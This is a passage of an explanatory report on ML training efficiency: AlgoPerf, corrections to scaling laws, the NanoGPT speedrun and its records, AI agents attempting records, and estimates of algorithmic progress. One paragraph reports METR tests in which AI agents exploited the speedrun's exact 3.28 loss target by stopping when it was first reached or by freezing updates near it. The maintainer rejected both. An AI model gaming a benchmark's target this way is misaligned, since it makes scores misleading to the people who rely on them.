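*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with two sets of rules for tuning. Entrants could change the update rule, the order of the data and the batch size, but not the model. Under external tuning, each entrant supplied one range of settings for all tasks. The organisers tried five combinations from that range and kept the fastest result. They did this five times with different seeds and took the median. Under self-tuning, an entry had to use one configuration for every task or tune itself during the run. The time limit was three times as long, and any time spent on tuning counted towards the entry's time.

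The score rewards reliability as well as speed. For each task, the organisers divide an entry's time by that of the fastest entry. They then find the share of tasks on which the entry is within a given factor of the fastest, and average this share over all factors from 1 to 4. An entry that always takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest scores 0.83, while one that is fastest on half the tasks and fails the rest scores 0.5.

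A team from Meta won the external-tuning contest with Distributed Shampoo, a matrix method. It trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a tuned relative of AdamW, though it was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks. Schedule Free AdamW, which needs no planned learning-rate decay, won the self-tuning contest. It trained 8% faster on average than the baseline and was the only self-tuning entry to beat it. These averages count a failed run as reaching the target just after the time limit, so they penalise failure only lightly.

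The organisers repeated runs because chance can affect whether an entry reaches the target in a single run. On ResNet-50, only one external-tuning entry reached the target in at least three of the five repetitions, but three others, including the winner and the baseline, reached it at least once.

Timing was also a problem because entrants could use either of two software frameworks, JAX or PyTorch, and at first the same task could run up to 60% slower in one than in the other. The organisers reduced most of these differences to within 12%, which is still more than the self-tuning winner's 8% lead, although neither framework had an overwhelming advantage.

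Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report a newer AlgoPerf round with 13 self-tuning entries, faster chips and a ninth task, language modelling. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, although it reached only six of the nine targets. The second-place entry's settings made it almost identical to AdamW. The best Muon entry came sixth but would have come first if every target had been 12% easier, so it seems to have narrowly missed several. This doesn't contradict the gains Wen and Qiu measured, because they tuned Muon for language models, whereas AlgoPerf tested whether one configuration works across very different tasks.

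Scoring the first contest took about 49,240 hours on the eight-GPU machine, or more than five and a half years on a single machine. The organisers concluded that three repetitions would be enough, which would cut that time by 40%.

### How poor settings distorted a scaling law

Poor settings can also distort a scaling law, and one such error affected how developers allocated their compute. In both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules, the best model size grows as C^a, where C is compute, but Kaplan published an a of 0.73 and Hoffmann about 0.50. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, Kaplan's recommended model size therefore grows about eight times as much as Hoffmann's. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 trained on fewer than 2 tokens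 per parameter, compared with the 20 or so that Hoffmann's results recommend.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected an unfinished schedule. Kaplan's group had planned the decay for very long runs, so the learning rate barely fell in the shorter ones. Porian and colleagues tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting possible errors one at a time. They analysed over 900 runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

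| Correction | Exponent a | Growth in model size for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.84 | 6.8× |
| count the last layer's operations | 0.71 | 5.1× |
| shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 4.0× |
| complete the decay | 0.57 | 3.7× |
| tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 3.1× |

Completing the decay lowered the loss but barely changed the exponent. After the final correction, the exponent reached Hoffmann's value with a constant learning rate, so the unfinished schedule was not the main cause of the difference.

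The other three errors affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer, which turns the model's output into a probability for every token, understated the operations by about 10% in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest. The warmup always lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which for some small models was more than the best total amount of training. Each batch contained about 524,000 tokens, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. The small models therefore needed more text than they should have, which made the best model size seem to rise more steeply with the budget than it does.

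Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on counting. They attribute much of the gap to Kaplan's exclusion of embedding parameters, combined with the small scale of the experiments. When they simulated Hoffmann's study under those conditions, they got exponents close to Kaplan's. In Porian's experiments, the counting error explains about two-fifths of the change. However, Pearce and Song explain Kaplan's published exponent of 0.73, which already included a correction for batch size, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected result. Both papers support Hoffmann's rule.

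### A protocol and its price

A small group can avoid most of these errors cheaply. Suppose it rents the machine Karpathy used, which has eight H100s and costs $24 an hour, and achieves the same 50% utilization. Training a model of 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter, then takes eight minutes and costs about $3. The prices below are optimistic, since utilization may be lower for a model this small, and they exclude staff time.

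| Step | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the target, budgets and stopping point in advance | none | $0 |
| 2. Tune both methods with the same number of trials | 90 small runs | $280 |
| 3. Train both to the end of their schedules at 20, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter, with three seeds | 18 small runs | $130 |
| 4. Compare running times on the same machine, including all overhead | no extra runs | $0 |
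| 5. Repeat with ten times the parameters and ten times the text, with three seeds | 6 large runs | $1,900 |
| 6. Halve and double each method's learning rate at the larger size | 4 large runs | $1,250 |

The 90 tuning runs allow one pass through nine settings for each method, with five values per setting. Three seeds should be enough to detect a modest gain. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a multiplier of 1.1 corresponds to a loss gap of about 0.025 in the small model. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.005 between seeds, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.004. In the larger model, the gap would be only about 0.013, so the same variation would matter more.

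The group should publish the loss for each model size and training length, not just one speedup figure. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) argues that a single figure at fixed compute combines the effects of model size and data, which can differ.

Nearly 90% of the money goes to steps 5 and 6, which test whether the gain holds in a larger model. A group that can afford only the first four steps, at about $400, can still make a credible claim if it limits the claim to models of the size it tested.

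## Public contests in fast training

In a public contest, the organisers fix a target and the hardware, and entrants publish their code. Each record becomes the baseline for the next entrant, so rivals tune the baseline. The rules require a target-matched comparison, because a change counts only if it reaches the same result in less time.

Stanford researchers launched an early contest, DAWNBench, in 2017. Entrants trained an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, and the organisers ranked them by time and by cost. In 2018 a team led by the teaching group fast.ai finished in 18 minutes on 128 GPUs, for about $40. DAWNBench stopped taking entries in 2020, and MLPerf, an industry benchmark, replaced it. MLPerf's main division fixes the model and the optimizer, so it mostly compares chips and software, whereas AlgoPerf compares training algorithms. The NanoGPT speedrun lets entrants change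 nearly the whole training method, so it has produced the most detailed public record of efficiency gains.

### The rules of the NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan started the speedrun in May 2024. Entrants train a small language model on eight H100s until its loss on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, falls to 3.28. Karpathy's code for reproducing the smallest GPT-2 took 45 minutes to reach that loss. Entrants can change the architecture, the optimizer, the number of steps and the code, but they can't use different training text. According to Gundlach, the model may use only about 124 million parameters for each token.

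Between January 2025 and April 2026, the average record cut training time by only about 1.3%, so chance could easily produce a false one. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, found that the final loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Entrants therefore have to show that the average loss over several runs is below 3.28. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, describes a similar rule for its own tests in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The average over eight runs must be below 3.27859, which is far enough below 3.28 that chance alone would produce such a result about once in a thousand attempts.

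Timing is harder to standardise because two machines with the same chips can run at different speeds. djdumpling's rented machine took 85.9 seconds to run a record with an official time of about 81.8. To deal with this, according to METR's July study, the entrant times the old and new code on one machine, and the maintainer checks the difference and subtracts it from the old official time. When the official record was 86.10 seconds, one entrant measured 86.74 seconds for the old code and 86.22 for the new, so the record became 85.58. Official times are therefore running totals of measured savings, and small errors could build up over dozens of records.

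The record that djdumpling and two Yale classmates set in May 2026 is an example of how an entry works. They first cut the schedule from 1,440 steps to 1,410, which saved 1.64 seconds but raised the loss to 3.2832, missing the target. They then changed attention, the part of the model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Attention also repeats some of what the token already contains, so they subtracted a share of this repetition, using 36 extra parameters to learn how much to subtract. With this correction, the shorter schedule reached a loss of 3.2787. The correction added about 1.1 seconds, leaving a net saving of 0.55 seconds on their test machine and 0.6 in the official timing.

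### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes. In its April analysis, METR used the coding agent Claude Code to help classify each record by how original the idea was and where it came from. Shallow changes, such as upgrading a software library, and moderate ones, which took some expertise, together made training about 21 times faster. The total speedup was 31-fold and speedups multiply, so the deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

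The pattern is similar when the ideas are grouped by origin. Ideas that entrants imported directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times faster. By this classification, the contest deserves a modest share of the credit for a large gain. One record cut the time by 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently. The tool took more work to build than to adopt, so "shallow" describes the entrant's contribution better than the underlying idea.

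Progress slowed once entrants had caught up with existing research. Over the whole period to March 2026, the record improved about 6.5-fold a year. From January 2025 to April 2026, it improved only about twofold a year, and no record in that time saved more than 8%. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invented change, compared with a third of the later ones. METR estimated in a July study that a change imported from existing research takes about two hours of work for each 1% saved, and an invented one about eight times as long.

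Gundlach's estimate of about 1.6-fold a year is lower because it spreads a gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026. It uses this period because many of the methods that entrants imported date from those years. It also counts only operations, with the text and model size held fixed. Fewer operations explain nearly all of the fall in time over the whole contest, though faster code mattered more in some periods. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists changes from 2025 with a rough saving for each. Those it labels machine learning save 19 seconds in total, and those it labels engineering save 9.

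People found these improvements with little hardware. METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the first 82 records between them. Each had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one worked mostly on a single free GPU. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. They worked mostly on ideas that failed, which the list of records doesn't show. METR estimates that all the successful entries together took about 1,650 hours of work, or roughly $250,000 at $150 an hour.

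On 28 October 2026, Brunborg (2026) reported in *N-gram hinted language modeling* that the record had fallen again, from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. That is about six times faster than the previous record and about 400 times faster than the starting code. The new method gives the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. A table of n-grams can show, for example, which tokens usually follow "in the middle of". The network then has less to learn about common phrases, so its training can presumably focus on what the table can't predict.

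A rough calculation shows how much training this replaces. At their ordinary peak speed, eight H100s can perform about 5.3 × 10¹⁶ operations in 6.7 seconds. By the 6ND estimate, that is enough to train a model of 124 million parameters on about 70 million tokens, whereas the starting code used about 10 billion. Lower-precision arithmetic could double the number of tokens, but the model would still train on only a small fraction of the original text. A large model that trains on trillions of tokens learns common phrases anyway, so the hints may save it far less training. METR's and Gundlach's analyses predate this record, so their rates of progress don't include it.

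### Muon, from a speedrun record to trillion-parameter models

Muon is the clearest example of a speedrun idea that later proved useful in much larger models. Jordan introduced it in October 2024 in the third record, which cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, according to the record table in *modded-nanogpt*.

Most of a language model's parameters form matrices, large grids of numbers. For each matrix, the backward pass produces a gradient, a grid of the same shape that shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Muon updates the whole grid together, in four steps:

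1. It adds the new gradient to a running total of earlier ones, which fade over time. This total is called the momentum.
2. It divides the momentum by its overall size, so that no part of it is larger than 1.
3. It makes the different directions in the momentum roughly equal in strength.
4. It multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the parameters.

Only the third step is new. Any matrix is a sum of separate directions of change, each with a strength called a singular value. In a typical gradient, a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update moves the parameters mainly along those few. Muon gives the weak directions nearly the same influence as the strong ones. This may help because weak directions can carry information about rarer features of the text.

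Calculating singular values exactly is slow on GPUs, so Muon approximates the result with a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. Writing X for the scaled momentum, it repeats this calculation five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The calculation leaves the directions unchanged and turns each singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Over five repetitions, a value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. Starting values of 1 and 0.01 both end at about 0.70, so two directions that differed a hundredfold in strength come out almost equal.

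The method is only approximate, but more precision doesn't seem to help. In one of Prime Intellect's tests, the AI model Kimi K3 found numbers for the formula that brought the singular values much closer to 1. When it trained with them, the loss was 3.2890 instead of 3.2868, a difference small enough to be chance.

Muon adds little computation because it does this work once per step, however many tokens the step processes. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, where m is at least n, the five repetitions take at most 30n²m operations. Processing B tokens with the same matrix takes about 6nmB operations, so Muon increases computation by a fraction of at most 5n/B. With 768 rows and 524,288 tokens per step, as in the early records, this comes to 0.7%. Large models have larger matrices, but developers also train them with more tokens per step. With 16,384 rows and 16 million tokens, the overhead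 is about 0.5%. The increase in running time can be greater, because chips that each hold part of a matrix have to exchange data. Muon also uses less memory than AdamW, because it stores one running total for each parameter instead of two.

METR notes that developers later used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two leading open models from China. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 400,000 times as much as the speedrun's starting code used. Its developer, Moonshot AI, modified the speedrun version of Muon by adding weight decay, adjusting the update size to the shape of each matrix, and limiting some values inside attention that would otherwise have grown too large.

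Kimi K2 shows that Muon works at its scale but doesn't measure how much compute Muon saved. SourcePulse's project summary, *modded-nanogpt by KellerJordan*, says that Adam needs about 1.5 times as many training examples as Muon. Careful re-tests on models of around a billion parameters found gains of 1.1 to 1.4 times.

### Tricks that suit one size or one target

Other records may be of little use outside the contest. Jordan has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. Gundlach distinguishes gains that change steadily with size from tricks that work only at one size, such as a learning rate tuned for one model. However, the speedrun methods gave only slightly smaller gains in a 1.5-billion-parameter model than in the usual 124-million-parameter one. This suggests that most of the gains up to early 2026 remain after at least a twelvefold increase in model size.

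Some tricks save time only because the contest sets an exact target loss of 3.28. In METR's July tests, one AI agent kept training past the end of the planned schedule and stopped the first time the loss reached 3.28. Another stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer said he would reject both as too brittle, although stopping some updates late in training is a reasonable technique in general.

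Ideas that might help in longer runs can also fail in the contest. djdumpling's group tried AdEMAMix, an optimizer that averages gradients over tens of thousands of steps. A speedrun of fewer than 1,500 steps ends long before that average becomes useful. The group also tried starting with short passages of text and lengthening them during training, which should have saved about three seconds. But each change of length forced the software to recompile the code, and recompiling took more time than the shorter passages saved. In a run that lasts weeks, a few seconds of recompiling would not matter.

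djdumpling suggests another bias. A replacement for an existing component has to beat a version that people have tuned for months, whereas an addition only has to be better than nothing. The contest may therefore favour small additions over better replacements. This would help explain why the code has accumulated so many small corrections to attention, each with its own settings.

### What AI agents have contributed

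The speedrun suits AI agents because a trial takes minutes and the score is a single number. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce known records. In each of 19 tasks, the agent received the previous record's code, sometimes with a hint about the next improvement. Agents at the time struggled even with detailed hints.

In an April analysis, METR found four records from late 2025 and early 2026 that the official list credits jointly to an AI agent and a human, and it rated none of them as deep. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had ignored a setting for months. METR points out that these records resemble recent human ones, so four examples can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

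Larger tests have used the speedrun's optimizer track, which fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, that completed about 10,000 runs in two weeks in May. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents used about 14,000 chip-hours, or about $42,000 at $3 an hour.

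The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they relied heavily on human ideas. Claude's best entry used Contra-Muon, a variant that a human contributor had just published. When Prime Intellect required the agents to propose only new ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline. The agents also made some of the errors that undermine comparisons run by humans. They tested new optimizers without first retuning the learning rate, and the GPT-5.5 agent stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished decaying.

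In August, Prime Intellect reported 153 runs with 18 AI models, this time without internet access. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap to the latest human claim of 2,600. It also beat the best human entry from May without access to new human entries. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. Most found similar ideas, but the better ones ran better experiments, repeating borderline tests and returning to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the method. Weaker agents sometimes abandoned an idea because of a bug in their own code.

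The ranking of similar agents is uncertain, because two runs with the same AI model could differ by about 54 steps after a day. The software around the model seems to matter less than this variation. *Prime Agent* (2026) gave three models different sets of tools for running experiments and found that the tools had little effect on their final records compared with the differences between runs.

Agents have found it harder to improve the main speedrun code, which people had already optimised through dozens of records. METR's July study started six AI models from record 78 and gave each up to $10,000 for chips and model use. Repeated checks showed that Claude Opus 4.8 had saved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the two oldest models' apparent gains were noise. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads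 text.

METR compared these gains with the estimated $2,500 of human labour per 1% improvement. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human labour, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the dollar figures.

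A more specialised system did somewhat better. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's automated research system cut the speedrun time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, or about 2.8%. In a contest to train a small model for five minutes on one GPU, the system lowered the loss from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte. Recursive estimates that its method reaches an earlier result about 1.3 times as fast as the previous best entry. The larger gain in the less crowded contest suggests that an agent's score depends a good deal on how much work people have already put into the contest.

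### What happens when the contest fixes something else

Several newer contests use the same kind of small language model but fix different quantities. The winning ideas differ accordingly.

| Contest | What the rules fix | Score | Ideas that do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, main track | eight H100s, training text, loss of 3.28 | time | shorter schedules, faster code, lookup tables |
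| NanoGPT speedrun, optimizer track | model, training text, loss of 3.28 | steps | better updates, even if each is slow |
| nanochat's time-to-GPT-2 | eight H100s, benchmark score | time | lower precision, a better model size |
| Parameter Golf | 16 million bytes, ten minutes on eight H100s | bits per byte | compression, repeated layers |
| NanoGPT Slowrun | a small amount of training text | loss | large models, many passes, expensive optimizers |

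Even the speedrun's two tracks favour different methods. The best agents on the optimizer track used SOAP, a matrix optimizer that does more work per step than Muon, for some of the layers. The extra work doesn't affect a score based on the number of steps, but on the main track, which is scored by time, SOAP would have to save more time than it added.

nanochat's contest is closer to ordinary model development. nanochat's documentation requires a CORE score above 0.256525, the score of the largest GPT-2, and lets entrants choose the model's size. The best size lies between two of nanochat's standard models, with 24 and 26 layers. Entrants can therefore train the smaller one for longer or the larger one for less time. They can also use 8-bit arithmetic, which makes each step slightly less effective but much faster. The optimizer track would penalise that choice, because it would need more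 steps.

The contest rules also require any change to work at other model sizes, which excludes many narrow tricks. Some speedrun methods have still met this requirement. Karpathy said that many of the improvements behind nanochat's three-hour run came from the speedrun code (quoted in Willison, 2026). That run used about six times as many operations as the speedrun's starting code. Because the contest's target is a benchmark score, entrants could still gain an advantage by training on text that resembles the benchmark's questions.

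OpenAI's Parameter Golf limits storage as well as time. According to its documentation, the model and code together must be smaller than 16,000,000 bytes, and training must take less than ten minutes on eight H100s. *Record* (2026), an entry from early April, reached 1.0856 bits per byte. It stored its parameters at low precision and ran some layers twice. Reusing layers gives the model more processing for the same number of bytes.

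The same entry shows how much the evaluation method can matter. In one run, compressing the model worsened its result from 1.0900 to 1.1024, but scoring each token with more of the preceding text improved it to 1.0855. A late-April entry, also titled *Record*, reached 1.0511. Its last improvement, about 0.003, came from test-time training, which continues to adjust the model on the test text. Neither technique makes the original training more efficient. The storage limit would rule out any large table of n-grams, which the speedrun's limit on parameters used per token allows.

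NanoGPT Slowrun measures data efficiency. It gives entrants 100 million tokens of FineWeb and encourages them to use as much compute as they can to reach the lowest loss. The baseline trains for about 47 minutes on eight H100s and reaches a loss of 3.402, which is worse than the speedrun's target and takes hundreds of times as long as the current speedrun record. Entrants can make many passes through the text with a large model, provided they prevent it from memorising the text. They can also train many candidate models and keep the best. Most of these methods would do badly in a contest on time.

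None of these contests scores operations directly. Time on fixed chips has been a good substitute in the speedrun, but Gundlach warns that it becomes less reliable as runs get shorter, because loading data and preparing the code take up more of the total. In a run of 6.7 seconds, a delay of half a second is more than 7% of the time. A second score for operations would show whether an entry trained with fewer operations or started faster.

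## How far required compute has fallen, compared with the growth of budgets

The speedrun follows one small model on one type of machine. To measure how fast required compute has fallen in the rest of the field, researchers have to compare models that different groups built at different times, often with incomplete records. The longest such comparison starts in 2012.

### Images, translation and games

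Hernandez and Brown tracked the least compute that had matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet at each date. Training AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. In 2019 EfficientNet-b0 matched it with 6.0 × 10¹⁵, or 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. OpenAI, where both authors worked, published the result alongside figures for other tasks. The last column of the table converts each figure to a yearly rate.

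| Result to match | Newer system | Time between them | Fall in compute | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | EfficientNet-b0 | 7 years | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |
| seq2seq (English to French) | Transformer | 3 years | 61-fold | 3.9-fold |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | AlphaZero | 1 year | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| OpenAI Five (the video game Dota 2) | OpenAI Five Rerun | 3 months | 5-fold | 625-fold |

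A yearly rate calculated from a short period is a poor guide to the long run. Dota training is unlikely to need 625 times less compute after a year, because a team that repeats its own project can skip whatever failed the first time, but only once. In the AlexNet series, required compute fell about 1.4-fold a year between 2014 and early 2017, then 1.9-fold a year over the next two years.

Hernandez and Brown were cautious about their figures. They had few data points on few tasks, all of which had attracted a lot of investment, and they counted only the final training run. They also pointed out that a target has to exist before anyone can match it with less compute. The first system to do something new may have reduced the compute required from an impossible amount to a large one, but their method doesn't count that reduction.

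Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to many ImageNet classifiers at once, with terms for compute, data and the date. They found that better methods halved the compute required every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year, and that methods had contributed about as much to progress as larger budgets. Over seven years, a nine-month halving time gives a reduction of about 650-fold, far more than Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold. But Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from 4 to 25 months, and Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well within it.

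### Eleven years of language models

The most cited estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected over 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and the Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text). For each model they needed the loss, number of parameters, amount of training text and date.

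They then adapted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues so that parameters and tokens become more valuable as methods improve. In its basic form, the model is

L = E + A/(N × e^(pt))^α + B/(D × e^(qt))^β

t is the time in years, p is the rate at which better methods raise the value of each parameter, and q is the corresponding rate for tokens. After t years, a developer can reach the same loss with N × e^(−pt) parameters and D × e^(−qt) tokens. Because training compute is 6ND, it falls by a factor of e^((p+q)t). The central estimate was that required compute halved every eight months, which corresponds to p + q of about 1.04 and a 2.8-fold fall each year.

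The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, which compounds into a very wide range of totals. Over 11 years, the reduction could be anywhere from about 700-fold (halving every 14 months) to almost 90 million-fold (halving every 5 months). Gundlach and colleagues quote a total of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023, but halving exactly every eight months would give 93,000-fold over the same period. Because the usual summaries of this one study differ fourfold in the total they imply, the yearly rate is safer to remember.

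Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger budgets and 5% to 40% to better methods. The ranges are wide because many combinations of the fitted constants explain the data almost equally well. Budgets and methods both improved over the period, so the fit has to separate their effects using differences between models from the same year.

### How fast budgets have grown

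Budgets grew faster than methods improved in those years. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program. The most widely used later figure, which covers 2010 to 2024, comes from Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024). The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 fits this trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67 times as much as GPT-3 had used 2.8 years earlier, or growth of 4.5-fold a year.

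The trend has been less steady since then. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the latest year without much growth in training compute. The calculations below use 4.5-fold as a long-run average, but a single company's budget can stay flat for two years and then jump.

Because effective compute is training compute times the compute multiplier, the two growth rates multiply. If budgets grow 4.5-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, effective compute grows about 13-fold. Scaling laws relate performance to the logarithm of compute, so the fairest way to compare their contributions is by logarithms. On that basis, methods account for 41% of the growth and budgets for 59%. Methods contribute more than budgets only if they improve more than 4.5-fold a year, and several recent estimates of their improvement are higher than that.

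The two rates are also connected. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on compute produces better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test ideas. If that is right, methods would have improved more slowly had budgets stayed flat, and the 41% overstates what they could have achieved alone.

### Two ways to estimate the recent rate

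Ho, who also led the 2024 study, surveyed the estimates for language models and sorted them by method. One method is to pick a capability level, find each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and plot the compute against the release date. The slope of a line through these points is the rate at which the required compute fell. Hernandez and Brown used this method for their AlexNet series.

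The line needs few assumptions, but it is often based on only a handful of models. Ho found results as high as 30,000-fold a year and even 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million. The second figure comes from converting a fivefold fall within one month to a yearly rate. Researchers can discard such results and take the median of many lines, but Ho says that having to do so weakens his trust in the method.

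Aaron Scher (2025) used lines of this kind in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He paired Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on a composite benchmark index for models released from 2023 to 2025, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Because this is catch-up progress, part of the gain may come from distillation.

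The other method is to fit a statistical model to all the data, as the 2024 study did. This uses far more data, but a wrong assumption about how compute, capability and time are related will distort the answer. Ho and colleagues used the same method in their later benchmark study, and they describe their rates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Their published numbers allow a rough check. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Within a model family, capability rises by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Budgets that grow 4.5-fold a year therefore add 0.168 × ln 4.5, or 0.25, which leaves 0.30 for better methods. Dividing 0.30 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about a 6-fold fall in required compute each year. The steepest of the three families they measured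 gives a 3.5-fold fall, and the shallowest gives 22-fold. The main uncertainty is how much extra compute would have helped without better methods, which can be estimated from only a few model families.

Comparing a single pair of models gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. Ho compared this gap with how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and estimated that the compute required for a given score fell 2- to 5-fold a year. Over five years, that compounds to between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

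Most of these estimates miss much of the improvement that comes after pretraining. Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, are a large example. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, concluded that on some benchmarks these models were as big an improvement as the Transformer. Converting that result into a yearly rate would be a mistake, because it was a single jump on tests that suit step-by-step reasoning.

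In his survey, Ho's best guess was that the compute needed to match a given result falls about 10-fold a year across all training, including the stages after pretraining. His 80% interval was 2- to 50-fold, and he acknowledged that the guess was not firm. Including their error bars, the estimates he surveyed range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

| Estimate | Result held fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Range | Methods' share if budgets grow 4.5-fold |
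|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | | 26% |
| Patel and Han | ten easy benchmarks, small runs | 1.9-fold | | 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 | 38% |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | loss on two sets of text | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | 41% |
| Rough check on Ho and colleagues | combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 3.5 to 22 | 54% |
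| Anson Ho's best guess | overall capability | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 60% |
| Scher | combined benchmarks | | 16 to 60 | 65% to 73% |

Some of the ranges are confidence intervals and others come from varying one assumption, so they are not equivalent. The rate for Patel and Han comes from multiplying their two results for 2019 to 2025, a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. The estimates rise down the table mostly because the targets change from old or small models to recent, capable models that had further training after pretraining.

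Ho's interval is wide enough to matter in practice. If required compute falls 2-fold a year, matching GPT-4 three years after its release takes 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10-fold a year it takes 2.1 × 10²², and at 50-fold it takes 1.7 × 10²⁰, which a machine with eight H100s could do in about half a day.

### When richer developers also have better methods

Parker Whitfill has raised a more basic objection to the statistical fits. The 2024 model assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any date, so differences between models from the same year must come from size and data. Ho accepts that this assumption is clearly false. A well-funded company can hire better researchers and run more experiments, so its models probably benefit from better methods as well as more compute. In that case, the fit attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods.

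A simplified version shows how much this could matter. Let c and g be the natural logarithms of the yearly growth in budgets and in methods. Suppose that at any date, a developer with 1% more compute than its rivals has methods that are ρ% more efficient. If the fit ignores this, it will estimate

g′ = (g − ρc) / (1 + ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, a company with ten times the compute has methods about 3.2 times as efficient. At that value, if budgets grow 4.5-fold a year and methods improve 10-fold, the fit will give an estimate of only 2.8-fold. This happens to match the published estimate for language models, but nobody knows the true value of ρ.

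The error can also go the other way if small developers have the more efficient models, for instance because they train on answers from larger models. If a developer with ten times the compute is only half as efficient, ρ is about −0.3, and a true rate of 3-fold looks like 9-fold. Ho says progress might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Drawing lines through the models that used the least compute avoids this assumption, but relies on far fewer models.

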